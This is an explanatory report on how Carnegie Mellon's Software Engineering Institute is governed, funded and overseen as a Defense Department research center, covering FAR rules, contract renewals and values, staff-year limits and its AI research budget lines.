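# The Carnegie Mellon Software Engineering Institute: Funding, Federal Contract and Defense Department Oversight

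## What the institute is and the rules that bind it

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a research center in Pittsburgh that Carnegie Mellon University runs for the US Department of Defense (DoD). It opened in 1984 and works on software engineering, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence, mostly for military offices and partly for civilian agencies. Its cybersecurity program, CERT, dates from 1988. In 2017 the institute had about 615 employees, roughly 70 percent of them in technical work, according to a presentation by its then chief strategy officer (Ward, 2017, *Carnegie Mellon University Software Engineering Institute (SEI) Overview*).

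The Department of Defense's *Carnegie Mellon University Software Engineering Institute* describes a current project in which SEI staff are helping the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation look for vulnerabilities in mission-critical software. They write prototype tools that imitate parts of known cyber threats and fit them into the test office's existing procedures. The engineers can't do this without access to systems and data that belong to the department or its suppliers, and the SEI's legal status exists in large part to give them that access.

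### A federally funded research and development center

The institute is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), which a university, nonprofit or company runs under a long-term federal agreement to meet research needs that agencies and ordinary contractors cannot meet as well. This definition comes from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for federal purchasing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Defense Research Centers* (2022) that the Defense Department (DoD) sponsored ten FFRDCs and committed about $2.6 billion to them in fiscal year 2021.

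DoD says it keeps these centers outside the government because it cannot recruit and keep enough specialists on its own payroll, and because an outside body has more freedom in how it hires and manages them (*Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers*, undated web page).

The department sorts its ten centers by what they produce. Five study and analysis centers, three of them at RAND, write analyses and advice for policy-makers. Two systems engineering and integration centers, one at the Aerospace Corporation and one at MITRE, help DoD specify, buy and test complex systems. Three research and development laboratories build prototypes and pass new technology on to users: MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a cryptology center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and the SEI. The SEI is one of the small centers. For fiscal 2021, GAO recorded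 203 staff years of technical effort (the unit DoD uses to ration FFRDC labor) at the SEI, compared with 1,134 at Lincoln Laboratory and 2,042 at MITRE's center.

### The bargain: access in return for restraint

For decades FAR section 35.017 set out the terms of the arrangement, and older documents still cite it. An FFRDC gets more access than a normal contractor to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, and to government employees, equipment and facilities. In return, it must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence. It must stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, and it may not use its privileged access to compete with private companies.

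The institute's access to contractors' work and the ban on its competing with them depend on each other. A defense contractor has little reason to let a rival's engineers read its source code, but more reason to accept engineers who cannot bid against it. The ban also matters when the institute advises the government as a buyer, because an adviser with a stake in the outcome would be worse than none. The Defense Department's standing policy on these centers, Instruction 5000.77, *DoD Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC) Program* (2018), allows FFRDC staff to support acquisition planning and even source selection, the choice of a winning bidder, under the oversight of federal officials.

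The instruction defines an organizational conflict of interest as any past, present or planned interest, direct or indirect, that may weaken the organization's ability to give impartial and technically sound advice, or may give it an unfair competitive advantage.

Under section 35.017, an FFRDC may not compete with other organizations for a federal request for proposals unless the contract is for running an FFRDC. Congress loosened this rule in a 1994 defense act for DoD's three laboratories, including the SEI. They may answer solicitations for programs that promote research, development, demonstration or the transfer of technology, which a RAND or MITRE center may not do. The DoD instruction also bars FFRDCs from commercial work, and from manufacturing unless legislation authorizes it. The SEI had some business customers before the instruction took effect. Ward projected $6.0 million of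 commercial income for fiscal 2017, about 4 percent of the total, with slightly more than half of the commercial income coming from education and training agreements.

The FAR's ban on competition applies to the center, not to its parent organization's other activities, so Carnegie Mellon itself can compete for other federal contracts. DoD requires that the parent's outside work not duplicate the center's core work, exploit information available only through the center, or create an actual or apparent conflict. It does not normally authorize the parent of an FFRDC to work for profit-making companies, but it makes an exception for universities. In the name of academic freedom, it also does not require universities to disclose what they do outside the FFRDC. DoD can still terminate the center if those activities conflict with the center's public purpose.

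"Independence" in these rules thus means freedom from commercial and other outside interests that could bias the SEI's technical advice. The SEI still answers to the Pentagon, which approves its projects and requires a process for reviewing its work before publication.

### The 2025 rewrite of the regulation

DoD contracting officers no longer use the text that still appears at FAR section 35.017. Executive Order 14275 of April 2025 called for limiting the FAR to provisions required by statute or necessary for sound procurement, and the FAR Council, the interagency body that writes the regulation, began posting rewritten parts that year. Part 35, which covers research contracts, shrank from 25 components to 20, according to a July notice from the General Services Administration (GSA 2025). The FFRDC rules moved into a new subpart, 35.4.

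| Subject | Old section | New section |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and definitions | 35.017 | 35.401, 35.402 |
| Sponsoring agreements | 35.017-1 | 35.403 |
| Establishing or changing an FFRDC | 35.017-2 | 35.404 |
| Using an FFRDC | 35.017-3 | 35.405 |
| Reviewing an FFRDC | 35.017-4 | 35.407 |
| Terminating an FFRDC | 35.017-5 | 35.408 |
| Master list of FFRDCs | 35.017-6 | 35.409 |
| Limit on creating new FFRDCs | 35.017-7 | 35.406 |

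The terms of the bargain stayed mostly the same after the move. Schwabe's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), a law firm's line-by-line comparison, shows mostly plainer wording: access "beyond that which is common to the normal contractual relationship" became "special access", and the duties of objectivity, freedom from conflicts and disclosure are now in a numbered list. A few edits could have small effects. The old ban on competition applied to requests for proposals, while the new text in *FAR Overhaul* covers competition "for Federal contracts", which seems somewhat wider. The old list of outside bodies that might give an FFRDC work included profit-making organizations. The new list omits them, but it only gives examples, so the omission is not a prohibition.

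The drafters also dropped a sentence that made the sponsor responsible for keeping other agencies' work within the center's mission. This probably changes little for the SEI, because Instruction 5000.77 separately requires the primary sponsor to approve all work, including work for agencies outside DoD.

The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* told defense contracting officers to use the rewritten text in place of the codified one from February 1, 2026. (The Department of Defense adopted the style "Department of War" in September 2025.) A class deviation is a standing departure from the FAR, and this one lasts until the department rescinds it or it is incorporated into the FAR and its defense supplement. The memorandum also replaced the matching part of that supplement, and the new version again names the SEI among the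 laboratories that may answer research solicitations.

The FAR Council proposed the permanent regulation on September 18, 2026, and took comments until October 19, but gave no date for the final rule, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). For now, subpart 35.4 governs DoD's contracting officers through the deviation.

### Who does what

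Several offices handle the SEI, but news of its contracts tends to mention only the Air Force. The contracting office at the Air Force's Life Cycle Management Center, at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts, awards and administers the contract, but the Air Force does not sponsor the institute. The 2015 contract number, FA8702-15-D-0002, starts with an Air Force code because that office awarded the contract.

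The Office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering (the Research and Engineering office) sponsors the SEI. For all ten DoD centers, it sets policy, assigns primary sponsors, and approves sponsoring agreements and the reviews that precede renewal. It also houses the SEI's own primary sponsor, which negotiates the agreement with Carnegie Mellon, approves the work and assesses performance every year. In 2022, GAO reported, that role belonged to the Deputy Chief Technology Officer for Science and Technology, with the Director for Science and Technology Foundations acting on that official's behalf. The Department of Defense web page gives a different title within the same office, so the under secretary is a safer point of reference than any lower post.

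Because of this dual role, the SEI's agreements and reviews are approved within the same chain of command that prepares them. The same is true of Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's center. By contrast, when the Air Force, as sponsor of the Aerospace center, drafts an agreement or completes a review, a different organization approves it.

Carnegie Mellon is the institute's parent organization and signs both the sponsoring agreement and the contract. Under the Department of Defense instruction, a parent must maintain conflict-of-interest policies, report any conflict as soon as someone identifies it, and designate an office for ethics compliance and training.

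Work sponsors are the offices that request work and pay for it. They can be anywhere in DoD or, with the primary sponsor's approval, in other agencies; the Department of Homeland Security was a large customer in 2017. A work sponsor writes a project description, explains why an FFRDC rather than another source should do the work, helps the center get the data it needs, and monitors progress. The test office in the example above is a work sponsor, so it can ask for a project but cannot put one on the contract by itself.

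The present division of labor dates from February 1, 2018, when DoD split the office of the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics in two, as Congress had required. Until then, that Under Secretary both oversaw DoD's FFRDC program and sponsored the SEI. One new office handles research and engineering, and the other handles acquisition and sustainment. According to GAO, oversight of the program went to Research and Engineering. Sponsorship of the SEI went there too, while the acquisition office kept sponsorship of some other centers, including RAND's National Defense Research Institute. Ellen Lord approved Instruction 5000.77 under the old title, and it took effect on January 31, the day before the split. Later administrative changes replaced the old office's name with the new ones.

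### The sponsoring agreement and the contract

Several documents govern the SEI, each more specific than the last. The FAR applies across the government. DoD's supplement to the FAR and DoD Instruction 5000.77 apply to all defense FFRDCs. The sponsoring agreement applies these rules to the SEI, and the contract puts the agreement into effect.

The FAR is flexible about the form of a sponsoring agreement, and its old text expressly allowed one inside a contract. DoD's instruction is stricter and calls for a stand-alone agreement between the primary sponsor and the parent organization. The under secretary must approve the agreement before anyone awards a contract, and the contract then incorporates it. The agreement lasts at most five years, and renewal requires a comprehensive review of whether DoD still needs the center.

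Much of the agreement describes permitted work. Its core statement sets out the center's purpose, mission and areas of competence, and the center may perform only work that fits them. In 2022, GAO listed seven areas for the SEI, including software engineering, cybersecurity and software assurance, computer science, and the measurement of software systems. Artificial intelligence was not listed separately, so AI projects had to qualify under these broader areas.

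The agreement must also cover how each side protects proprietary information, how the center handles retained earnings, and who owns which assets if the relationship ends. Under the agreement, the center may do some research on its own initiative. The Department of Defense instruction defines this as work the primary sponsor knows about but does not explicitly direct.

The contract funds the institute and sets out how work is ordered from it. According to GAO's profile, the contract awarded in July 2015 is an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract that reimburses costs and pays no fee. Under cost reimbursement, the government pays the university's allowable costs, within the contract's terms, rather than a fixed price for a result. All ten defense centers have some form of cost-reimbursement contract. Aerospace and the RAND Arroyo Center also receive a fee, an amount on top of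 costs that can cover such things as working capital, but Carnegie Mellon and MIT do not. Carnegie Mellon can still recover more than salaries and equipment, because allowable costs include indirect costs, or overhead.

An "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" contract sets the terms, a period and limits on the total, but leaves open how much work DoD will order. The government then issues task orders, annually in the SEI's case, which add specific projects and their funding to the contract.

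## How the contract is renewed and what its reported values mean

At least every five years, DoD must decide whether to keep the institute, and so far it has always chosen to. It renewed the SEI's contract in 1990, 1995 and 2000, awarded new contracts in 2005, 2015 and 2025, and used options to extend the existing contract by five years in 2010 and 2020.

### From review to award

A renewal starts with the primary sponsor's comprehensive review. The sponsor has to consider other sources for the work and assess how efficiently and effectively the center meets its needs. GAO reported that DoD's instruction calls for more evidence, including the number and dollar value of projects, the results of annual performance assessments, and any criticisms and what the center did about them.

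Renewing the contract takes most of a year. Before the 2005 contract, the government began reviewing the SEI in the summer of 2004, opened the solicitation in March 2005 and finished negotiating in June, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Carnegie Mellon Contracted for Software R&D*. In June 2010, the SEI announced that the review before that year's extension had begun in the summer of 2009 and ended with a recommendation to use the option.

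Under the FAR, the head of the sponsoring agency decides whether to continue or end the sponsorship based on the review. In DoD, the Research and Engineering office must also approve the review.

The government then needs a legal reason not to hold a competition. FAR section 6.302-3 allows an agency to skip full and open competition when it must award the contract to a particular source to establish or maintain an essential engineering, research or development capability that an FFRDC will provide. The agency must justify this in a document called a justification and approval. Once that document is in place, the Air Force's contracting office can make a sole-source award to Carnegie Mellon.

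The Air Force cited section 6.302-3 in its July 2025 award notice. The contract database HigherGov copied the notice under the title *Software Engineering Institute Federally Funded Research and Development Center* (2025). The notice gives only the legal authority and refers readers to an attached justification for the reasoning.

### The search for alternatives

DoD's instruction lists the alternatives a primary sponsor should consider: government staff, commercial and nonprofit contractors, university-affiliated organizations and other FFRDCs. The sponsor must explain why none of them could meet DoD's requirements as effectively as the FFRDC. The instruction does not specify how to assess the alternatives, and sponsors have used very different methods.

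The SEI's primary sponsor surveyed 91 customers, known as work sponsors, about how they had looked for other sources before requesting the SEI's help. According to GAO, they mentioned searching the internet and contacting other FFRDCs and known providers inside DoD. The respondents concluded that there was no feasible alternative.

That is weak evidence that no alternative exists, because everyone surveyed had already chosen the SEI. An office that hired a commercial firm instead would not be a work sponsor, at least for that project, and so would not have been asked. The respondents also had reason to defend their choice, because they had already had to justify using an FFRDC. The survey does show that people who know the work had looked for substitutes, some rather casually, and had not found one they considered workable.

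It also asked about individual projects. The sole-source award also settles the separate question of whether another university or nonprofit could run the institute.

Other sponsors searched more widely for alternatives. Lincoln Laboratory's sponsor convened independent technical experts to consider which organizations could run the same research program at the same level. The sponsor of the Center for Naval Analyses, a study center that serves the Navy, hired an outside firm, which narrowed 1,645 possible alternatives to 21 based on track record, past research and qualified staff. All 21 could supply the skills needed in their own fields, but the sponsor concluded that only the existing center had all the necessary skills in one organization.

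The Navy example suggests that a broad search will probably find capable organizations and the outcome will then depend on whether DoD insists on having all the capabilities in one place. A survey of existing customers cannot show how many candidates a similar search would find for the SEI's work.

### The dispute over sole-source awards

Some industry representatives object that other organizations could give DoD similar support, and members of Congress have questioned awarding these contracts without competition. In 2022 GAO examined ten written justifications covering nine of the ten defense centers (the cryptology center's justification is classified). In six of the justifications, sponsors acknowledged that other sources could meet some but not all of the requirements. In two, sponsors had no plans to open the award to competition because they considered their centers unique.

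The two sides agree on more than it first appears. A company may be able to do a particular SEI project, as it claims, but still be unable to replace the institute, as DoD argues.

More than half of DoD's justifications cited the centers' freedom from conflicts of interest, their understanding of the sponsor's needs, their ability to respond quickly when priorities change, and their technical knowledge and staff. Some also cited access to sensitive data, continuity of staff and the length of the relationship. GAO did not break these reasons down by center, so they describe DoD's justifications in general and may not match what it wrote about the SEI.

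Freedom from conflicts of interest is a strong reason to use an FFRDC rather than a company that sells software to the Pentagon. It does less to justify picking Carnegie Mellon without a competition, because another university or a nonprofit could accept the same restrictions and bid to run the center.

Continuity is a reason to keep the incumbent, since changing operators could drive away specialists who took years to learn DoD's systems. But this argument is partly circular, because any organization that holds the same contract for 40 years will have experienced staff and a long relationship with DoD, and each renewal without competition makes the next one easier to justify.

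GAO found that every primary sponsor had analyzed alternatives and that the justifications it could examine were in order. Because GAO described the sponsors' analyses and did not search the market itself, its finding is stronger evidence that DoD followed procedure than that nobody else could do the work.

### Contract values since 2005

Reports of the SEI's contract often give very different amounts for the same award, usually because the amounts cover different years. One amount covers only the new five-year period, another also includes an option that DoD has not used yet, and a third adds the value of the previous five years.

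| Year | Action | Value of the five-year period | Period ends | Other reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | New contract | $411.1 million | 2010 | |
| 2010 | Option used | $584 million | June 2015 | $995 million: 2005 and 2010 values combined |
| 2015 | New contract | $731,987,632 | June 2020 | $1.73 billion: includes the unused option |
| 2020 | Option used | $2,697,568,646 | June 2025 | $3,429,556,278: 2015 and 2020 values combined |
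| 2025 | New contract | $1,500,941,451 | June 2030 | $3,206,869,052: probably includes an unused option |

The institute announced a face value of $584 million for the 2010 extension, while Defense Industry Daily reported a $995 million modification. The larger amount was almost certainly the running total for the whole contract, since $584 million plus the $411.1 million from 2005 is $995.1 million.

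In 2015 the university publicized the contract's value with a five-year option included. The Defense Department's announcement, which the recruitment site ClearanceJobs reprinted in *Department of Defense Contracts Valued at $6.5 Million and Above*, listed the contract at $731,987,632 through June 2020. The university's release, Lynch's *CMU's Software Engineering Institute Contract Renewed by Department of Defense*, gave a ceiling of $1.73 billion for the five years plus the option. The option was therefore worth about $1.0 billion at that point.

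When DoD exercised the option in 2020, its value had grown to almost $2.7 billion. The announcement in ClearanceJobs' *Defense contracts valued at $7 Million and above* listed a cumulative value of $3,429,556,278, the exact sum of the 2015 and 2020 amounts. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Contract Renewed by Department of Defense* described the extension as worth "up to $2.7 billion". Neither DoD nor the university explained why the option had become 2.7 times as large.

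GAO's 2022 profile still listed a total of about $1.7 billion, half of DoD's cumulative figure. GAO appears to have used the 2015 ceiling and missed the increase.

### The two figures for 2025

DoD announced the current contract in June 2025 with a ceiling of $1,500,941,451 and work running to June 30, 2030, as reprinted in ClearanceJobs' *Department of Defense Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above* (2025). Carnegie Mellon's president, Farnam Jahanian, told staff that week that the contract would run for five years from July 1 with a ceiling of $1.5 billion. But the Air Force's award notice, dated July 1, lists $3,206,869,052 for the same contract.

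The $3.2 billion most likely covers ten years, the five that DoD announced and an optional five more. The same Air Force office renewed Lincoln Laboratory's contract three months earlier and published a similar pair of figures, so that contract is a good test of this explanation. DoD valued it at $12,213,406,028 through March 2030 in the announcement carried in ClearanceJobs' *Defense Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. The award notice, which SAM Daily (2025) copied, lists $26,329,555,747.

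The length of Lincoln Laboratory's contract is public. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Economic impact* describes a five-year basic period through March 2030 and a five-year option through March 2035. HigherGov lists the $26.3 billion ceiling with an ordering period that ends in March 2035. So the smaller amount covers five years and the larger one covers ten.

The Air Force has also described both contracts as ten-year agreements. In *Strategic Services' branch receives contracting unit award for 2025*, Collins quoted the contracting branch's chief, who put their combined value at approximately $30 billion. The amounts in the two award notices total $29.5 billion, while those in DoD's two announcements total only $13.7 billion.

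The differences between the reported values are also consistent with a second contract period priced slightly higher than the first. Subtracting DoD's announced ceiling of $1.50 billion from the value in the SEI's award notice leaves about $1.71 billion, 14 percent more than the ceiling. For Lincoln Laboratory, the remainder is 16 percent more than the value of the first five years. Price growth of 2.6 to 2.9 percent a year would produce roughly these increases.

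Still, it is an inference that the SEI's figure covers ten years. Neither DoD's announcement nor the university's release, *Renewed Mission*, mentions an option, although the university had mentioned one in 2015. Federal Compass' *2025 Renewal of the Carnegie Mellon University Software Engineering Institute* lists the $3.2 billion ceiling beside an expected completion date of June 2030, which does not fit a ten-year period unless the date leaves out the option. That page also gives the contract's duration as 60 years, presumably in place of 60 months, so it is weak evidence either way.

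The safer figure for comparing the award with earlier ones is $1.5 billion. Even if the option exists, DoD would have to complete another comprehensive review before extending the contract in 2030.

### Ceiling and spending

A ceiling limits how much DoD may order, and DoD commits very little of it on the day of the award. It obligated $500,000 when it awarded the SEI's 2015 contract, nothing when it used the option in 2020, and $416,000 in 2025. Lincoln Laboratory's 2015 contract had a ceiling of $3.1 billion for its first five years but guaranteed only $500,000 of work, according to MIT News. The small sums at the start of the SEI's contracts are probably guaranteed minimums too.

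The rest depends on task orders, and even an order's value can far exceed the money obligated under it. HigherGov lists a February 2020 SEI order at $800.4 million, of which DoD had obligated $355.6 million by May 2025.

GAO reported that defense obligations to the SEI were $83.7 million in fiscal 2021. Five years at that rate would total about $419 million, which suggests that DoD used roughly 16 percent of the $2.7 billion ceiling for the option that covered July 2020 to June 2025.

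The institute could hardly have used the option's full value at its present size. In fiscal 2021, DoD obligated about $412,000 for each of the SEI's 203 staff years of technical effort. At that rate, using the full value would take about 1,300 staff years annually, more than Lincoln Laboratory had.

But the $419 million estimate understates the total work under the contract because it assumes no growth after 2021 and leaves out customers outside DoD. The Software Engineering Institute's *Work with Us* says these customers must also use the Air Force contract for research and development. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Assisted Acquisition Cost Recovery Charge for Non-Department of Defense (DoD) Customers* (2024) sets out a separate charge for them.

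The SEI spent $120.4 million on research and development in fiscal 2021, $129.3 million in 2022, $130.1 million in 2023 and $147.4 million in 2024, according to federal survey data in the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers, by FFRDC*. It spent $157.0 million in fiscal 2025, according to the center's *FFRDC Research and Development Expenditures* (2026). The five-year total is $684 million, about a quarter of the value of the 2020 option. This comparison is approximate because the survey's fiscal years may not line up with the contract's years, which run from July to June.

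DoD supplied $141.5 million of the 2025 total, or 90 percent, and the Department of Homeland Security supplied $10.3 million. In 2024 DoD's share was 87 percent, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*. If the share was similar in 2021, civilian customers would account for less than half of the difference between GAO's $83.7 million and the survey's $120.4 million. The two figures also measure different things, since GAO counted money that DoD committed during the year and the survey counted money that the institute spent, some of which DoD may have committed earlier.

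Obligations under the new contract look small so far. Federal Compass lists three orders totaling $32.7 million, about 1 percent of $3.2 billion, with the latest from January 2026. But much of the work may still be running under the old contract. DoD has moved the potential end date of the 2020 order from June 2020 to June 2030. Work on existing orders can continue after a contract stops taking new ones, so any total of the SEI's current defense funding has to include both contracts.

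Comparisons between renewals also need caution, because a lower ceiling does not necessarily mean that DoD has cut the institute back. The 2025 ceiling is 44 percent lower than the 2020 option, but the SEI's annual research spending rose by 30 percent between fiscal 2021 and 2025. The new ceiling allows an average of $300 million a year, almost twice what the institute spent in 2025.

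## How projects and money reach the institute, including its AI work

Most of the SEI's money comes through small projects. In fiscal 2021 the institute had 195 defense projects, according to GAO, and DoD obligated $83.7 million to it, an average of about $429,000 and one staff year per project. In fiscal 2019 it had 222 projects and $76.3 million, so average funding per project grew by a quarter over two years. Work usually starts when a government office with a problem and a budget asks the institute for help. A smaller share of the money is core research funding, which comes from two Defense budget lines that carry the institute's name.

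### From request to task order

The Pentagon test office, for example, wanted tools to imitate cyber threats. The Department of Defense instruction requires such an office to submit a project description that covers its requirements, the research method, the schedule, the deliverables, and the estimated cost and staff years. A request can fail at this stage if the office actually wants extra staff, because FFRDC employees may not stand in for civil servants or support contractors.

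The office may talk to SEI staff while it writes the description. It may also discuss its needs with several FFRDCs to find the best fit, but it can't share one center's ideas with another without written consent. The institute can therefore help write its own assignments, which is sensible because customers may not know what is technically feasible. As a result, a government request does not show whose idea a project was.

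The SEI and its customer agree on the work in a project work plan. According to the SEI, the sponsoring agreement calls for this plan, and the Air Force contract enforces the requirement.

The primary sponsor must then approve the project before it goes on the contract. According to GAO, the sponsor determines that the work suits the FFRDC and that only that FFRDC can meet the customer's needs. The instruction is looser. Under it, the sponsor must find that the work is appropriate for the center and consistent with its core competencies, while the customer must justify using an FFRDC at all. Customers may consult several centers, which would have little point if only one could ever qualify, so the looser reading seems closer to the actual rule. On that reading, an approved project suits the SEI, but other organizations might also have been able to do it.

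After approval, the project goes to the Air Force contracting office at Hanscom. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DoW Project Sponsor Guide* (2026) describes the laboratory's version of this stage in detail. The laboratory has the same primary sponsor, contracting office and type of contract as the SEI, so the SEI's process is probably similar, though its forms may differ.

At Lincoln Laboratory, the customer signs an assessment that accepts the project's technical scope, total estimated cost and duration, and sends the money on a separate funding document. Once the contracting office has a complete package, it needs about 23 business days for an unclassified project and 25 for a classified one. No work may begin before the award. The office can reject a funding document over a missing project number or a handwritten correction. The laboratory normally takes research and development appropriations,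 so a customer that wants to pay from another kind of budget must justify this in a signed memo.

Any US agency may request a project, but according to the guide, Lincoln Laboratory has its own process for choosing which requests to accept.

An approved project may not receive its full estimated cost. That estimate is a ceiling, and the customer is committed only to the money it has already obligated. The customer can stop adding money at any time, but only the contracting officer can order the laboratory to stop work.

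A task order can cover many projects and grow over time. The SEI's large 2020 order had a potential value of $206.6 million when DoD issued it, according to HigherGov, and later changes raised this to about $800 million. Award databases are therefore a poor guide to what the institute does. For example, G2Xchange lists an order that the Air Force awarded and the Navy funded under the 2025 contract, but describes it only as operation of the institute. The listing doesn't show which Navy office asked for the work or what that office wanted.

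### The limit on staff years

Congress limits how much technical labor DoD may buy from its FFRDCs, so a customer with money and a suitable project may still have to wait. The limit is measured in staff years of technical effort, each nominally 1,810 paid hours of work by engineers, programmers, scientists and similar professionals, including consultants. Congress typically sets it each year in the defense appropriations act. GAO reported that the fiscal 2021 limit was 6,053 staff years for all ten centers, including 1,148 for the study and analysis centers. The SEI used 203, about 3 percent of the total.

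Each primary sponsor estimates what its center will need. The Research and Engineering office then gives every center an allocation of staff years and a matching dollar limit, and it can move staff years between centers during the year. Staff years that DoD has not funded by the end of the fiscal year expire. Under the instruction, the primary sponsor is to rank requests within the allocation and shift work over time to make room for new priorities.

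The SEI used 199 staff years in fiscal 2019, 206 in 2020 and 203 in 2021. When the total is nearly fixed, a new AI project has to take staff years from other work. This gives the primary sponsor more influence over the agenda than it would have if it only checked whether each project fit the mission. But GAO did not report how many requests the sponsor delayed or refused, so it is hard to say how often the limit on staff years constrains the institute. The total may also have stayed flat because demand was steady.

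The staff-year limit covers labor, while the dollar limit covers everything DoD buys with its allocation. An AI project that needs a lot of computing but few people could therefore use up the institute's dollars faster than its staff years.

This limit applies only to DoD appropriations, so a civilian agency can pay for SEI staff without using any of DoD's allocation. Congress also sets separate limits for work under the national and military intelligence programs, so a count of staff under the DoD limit can leave out much of a center's work. For example, GAO recorded only 6 staff years and $1.8 million in fiscal 2021 for the cryptology center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, because most of its work is for intelligence.

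The SEI's customers include defense intelligence agencies, so GAO's figures for the institute probably leave out some defense work as well. This may be another reason the obligations GAO reported are so much lower than the institute's research spending.

### Core research funding

Core research funding lets DoD support work that no customer has requested for a particular program. The money comes from two lines in the defense-wide research budget. Line 0602751D8Z pays for applied research, which explores ideas that could meet a known military need. Line 0603781D8Z pays for advanced technology development, which takes ideas closer to use. HigherGov's *Software Engineering Institute* describes the second line's purpose as developing software technologies, tools and practices and moving them quickly into use.

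The applied research line shows how a sponsor can change the institute's agenda through the budget. The line had no money in fiscal 2012 or 2013. For fiscal 2014, DoD asked for $11.1 million and named four areas of research, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Software Engineering Institute (SEI) Applied Research*. The first area was design principles for large software ecosystems that can grow and change, because DoD thought companies had made better use of them than it had.

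DoD planned to select the work using the "Heilmeier" criteria, a set of questions named after a former director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The questions cover what researchers are trying to do, how people do it today, what is new in the approach and who would benefit. Funding for each area could change from year to year.

By fiscal 2026, AI had become central to the line. HigherGov's *Software Engineering Institute (SEI) Applied Research*, a summary of DoD's budget justification, lists several AI priorities:

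- Verification and validation of AI-enabled systems, meaning checks that a system meets its specification and does what its users need. The aim is to predict more accurately how complex software will behave in environments where nobody has tested it.
- New methods for AI-generated software, and ways to combine different kinds of AI models.
- Protection of the training data behind automated code generation and vulnerability analysis, and removal of security flaws as software tools generate code.
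- Study of the operating boundaries of machine-learning algorithms in cybersecurity, where some events unfold in less than a second.

The line's general purpose has changed much less than its research topics. In 2014 DoD wanted a long-term advantage over adversaries in software-intensive systems, and in 2026 it was still concerned about keeping its lead as other countries caught up. DoD could therefore redirect the research toward AI without changing the line's purpose.

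DoD can steer the institute directly through the budget lines, but the amounts are small and falling. The following figures come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which lists its research, development, test and evaluation programs.

| Budget line | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2026, enacted | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied research (0602751D8Z) | $10.9 million | $8.8 million | $7.1 million |
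| Advanced technology development (0603781D8Z) | $16.4 million | $12.8 million | $10.2 million |
| Total | $27.3 million | $21.5 million | $17.3 million |

The 2027 request is 37 percent below the 2025 total. If Congress enacts it, funding for the applied research line will fall below its previous low of $7.9 million in fiscal 2016, even before adjusting for inflation.

DoD requested $344 billion for research, development, test and evaluation in fiscal 2027, up from $210 billion in 2026. The 2026 total combines the enacted annual budget with planned spending under a separate law. But Lincoln Laboratory, like the SEI, would lose core money, with its applied research line falling from $46.9 million to $10.0 million. The department's list includes the amounts but no reasons. For 2026, HigherGov's summary attributes the reduction in the SEI's applied research line to economic assumptions and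 changes in FFRDC funding.

In fiscal 2025 the two lines equaled about 19 percent of the $141.5 million of DoD money the institute spent on research. If total spending stayed the same, the amount requested for 2027 would equal about 12 percent. The comparison is rough because the institute may spend DoD money the year after receiving it. Still, less core funding would make the research agenda more dependent on offices that pay for help with their own programs, and those offices have less reason to fund AI research that may take years to become useful.

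Core funding is also hard to plan around. In March 2014, DoD expected to spend $9.2 million on the applied research line in fiscal 2016, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Software Engineering Institute (SEI) Applied Research* (2014). A year later it requested $8.8 million, according to the office's *Software Engineering Institute (SEI) Applied Research* (2015). The line ended up with 13 percent less than the $9.2 million originally planned.

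### Customers outside the Defense Department

Other federal agencies buy the SEI's research through the same Air Force contract. The primary sponsor must find that the work fits the institute's mission and will not harm its work for DoD. The agency also needs legal authority, usually the Economy Act, to place an order through another department. The act allows such orders when an agency cannot get the work more conveniently or economically directly from a company. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, the agency must sign an interagency agreement that states the legal authority, the work required, the dollar limits and the source of the money.

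The Air Force charges these customers for handling their orders. In fiscal 2024 it charged $1,150 to start an unclassified project and $1,315 for a special or classified one, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center. Adding money to a project cost $435, and changing the requirements in a project work plan cost $750. The charge applies to each line of accounting, so a customer that pays from several accounts pays it several times.

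A customer that started a $500,000 project and added money twice from the same account would have paid $2,020 in fees, or 0.4 percent. That is too little to discourage many agencies. The Air Force passes the fees to the US Treasury to cover the government's administrative costs, so the SEI doesn't keep them.

The DoD instruction lets any primary sponsor approve work for other federal agencies, so descriptions of the SEI as the only DoD-sponsored FFRDC allowed to work for organizations outside the department are wrong about government customers. The Air Force's charge applies to customers of both the SEI and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which has published a separate guide for customers outside DoD. In 2025, Carnegie Mellon University made the narrower claim that the SEI is the only FFRDC in the country focused on software engineering, AI and cybersecurity. That focus gives the SEI no special right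 to outside customers.

The rules for companies are less clear. The SEI says on its "Work with Us" page that industry research sponsors get early access to results and can use them to gain an edge over competitors. It names PNC Bank and American Express as members of a cyber intelligence consortium. But the DoD instruction's ban on commercial work covers work on behalf of a company that adds to the company's profit or competitive advantage, so on its face the instruction prohibits the service that the SEI advertises.

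The conflict in wording has a few possible explanations. The page calls the consortium "recently formed", so some of its text may predate the 2018 instruction. The instruction also allows the primary sponsor to approve work with industry on technology transfer, and has a procedure for requesting exceptions to rules not set by statute. The conflict therefore does not prove that the SEI is breaking the rules, but a company should not assume from the page that it can hire the institute as it would a consulting firm.

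Companies are a minor source of research money. All sources other than DoD and the Department of Homeland Security together supplied about $5 million of the institute's $157.0 million in research spending in fiscal 2025. That figure might not include income from training courses.

### Who asked for the AI work

In the applied research line, DoD pays for AI work and sets the broad topics. In its budget documents, it asks for better ways to check AI-enabled systems, which any military program might use but a single program office might not want to pay for. SEI researchers may still have suggested many of the individual projects, since the Heilmeier questions are for judging proposals.

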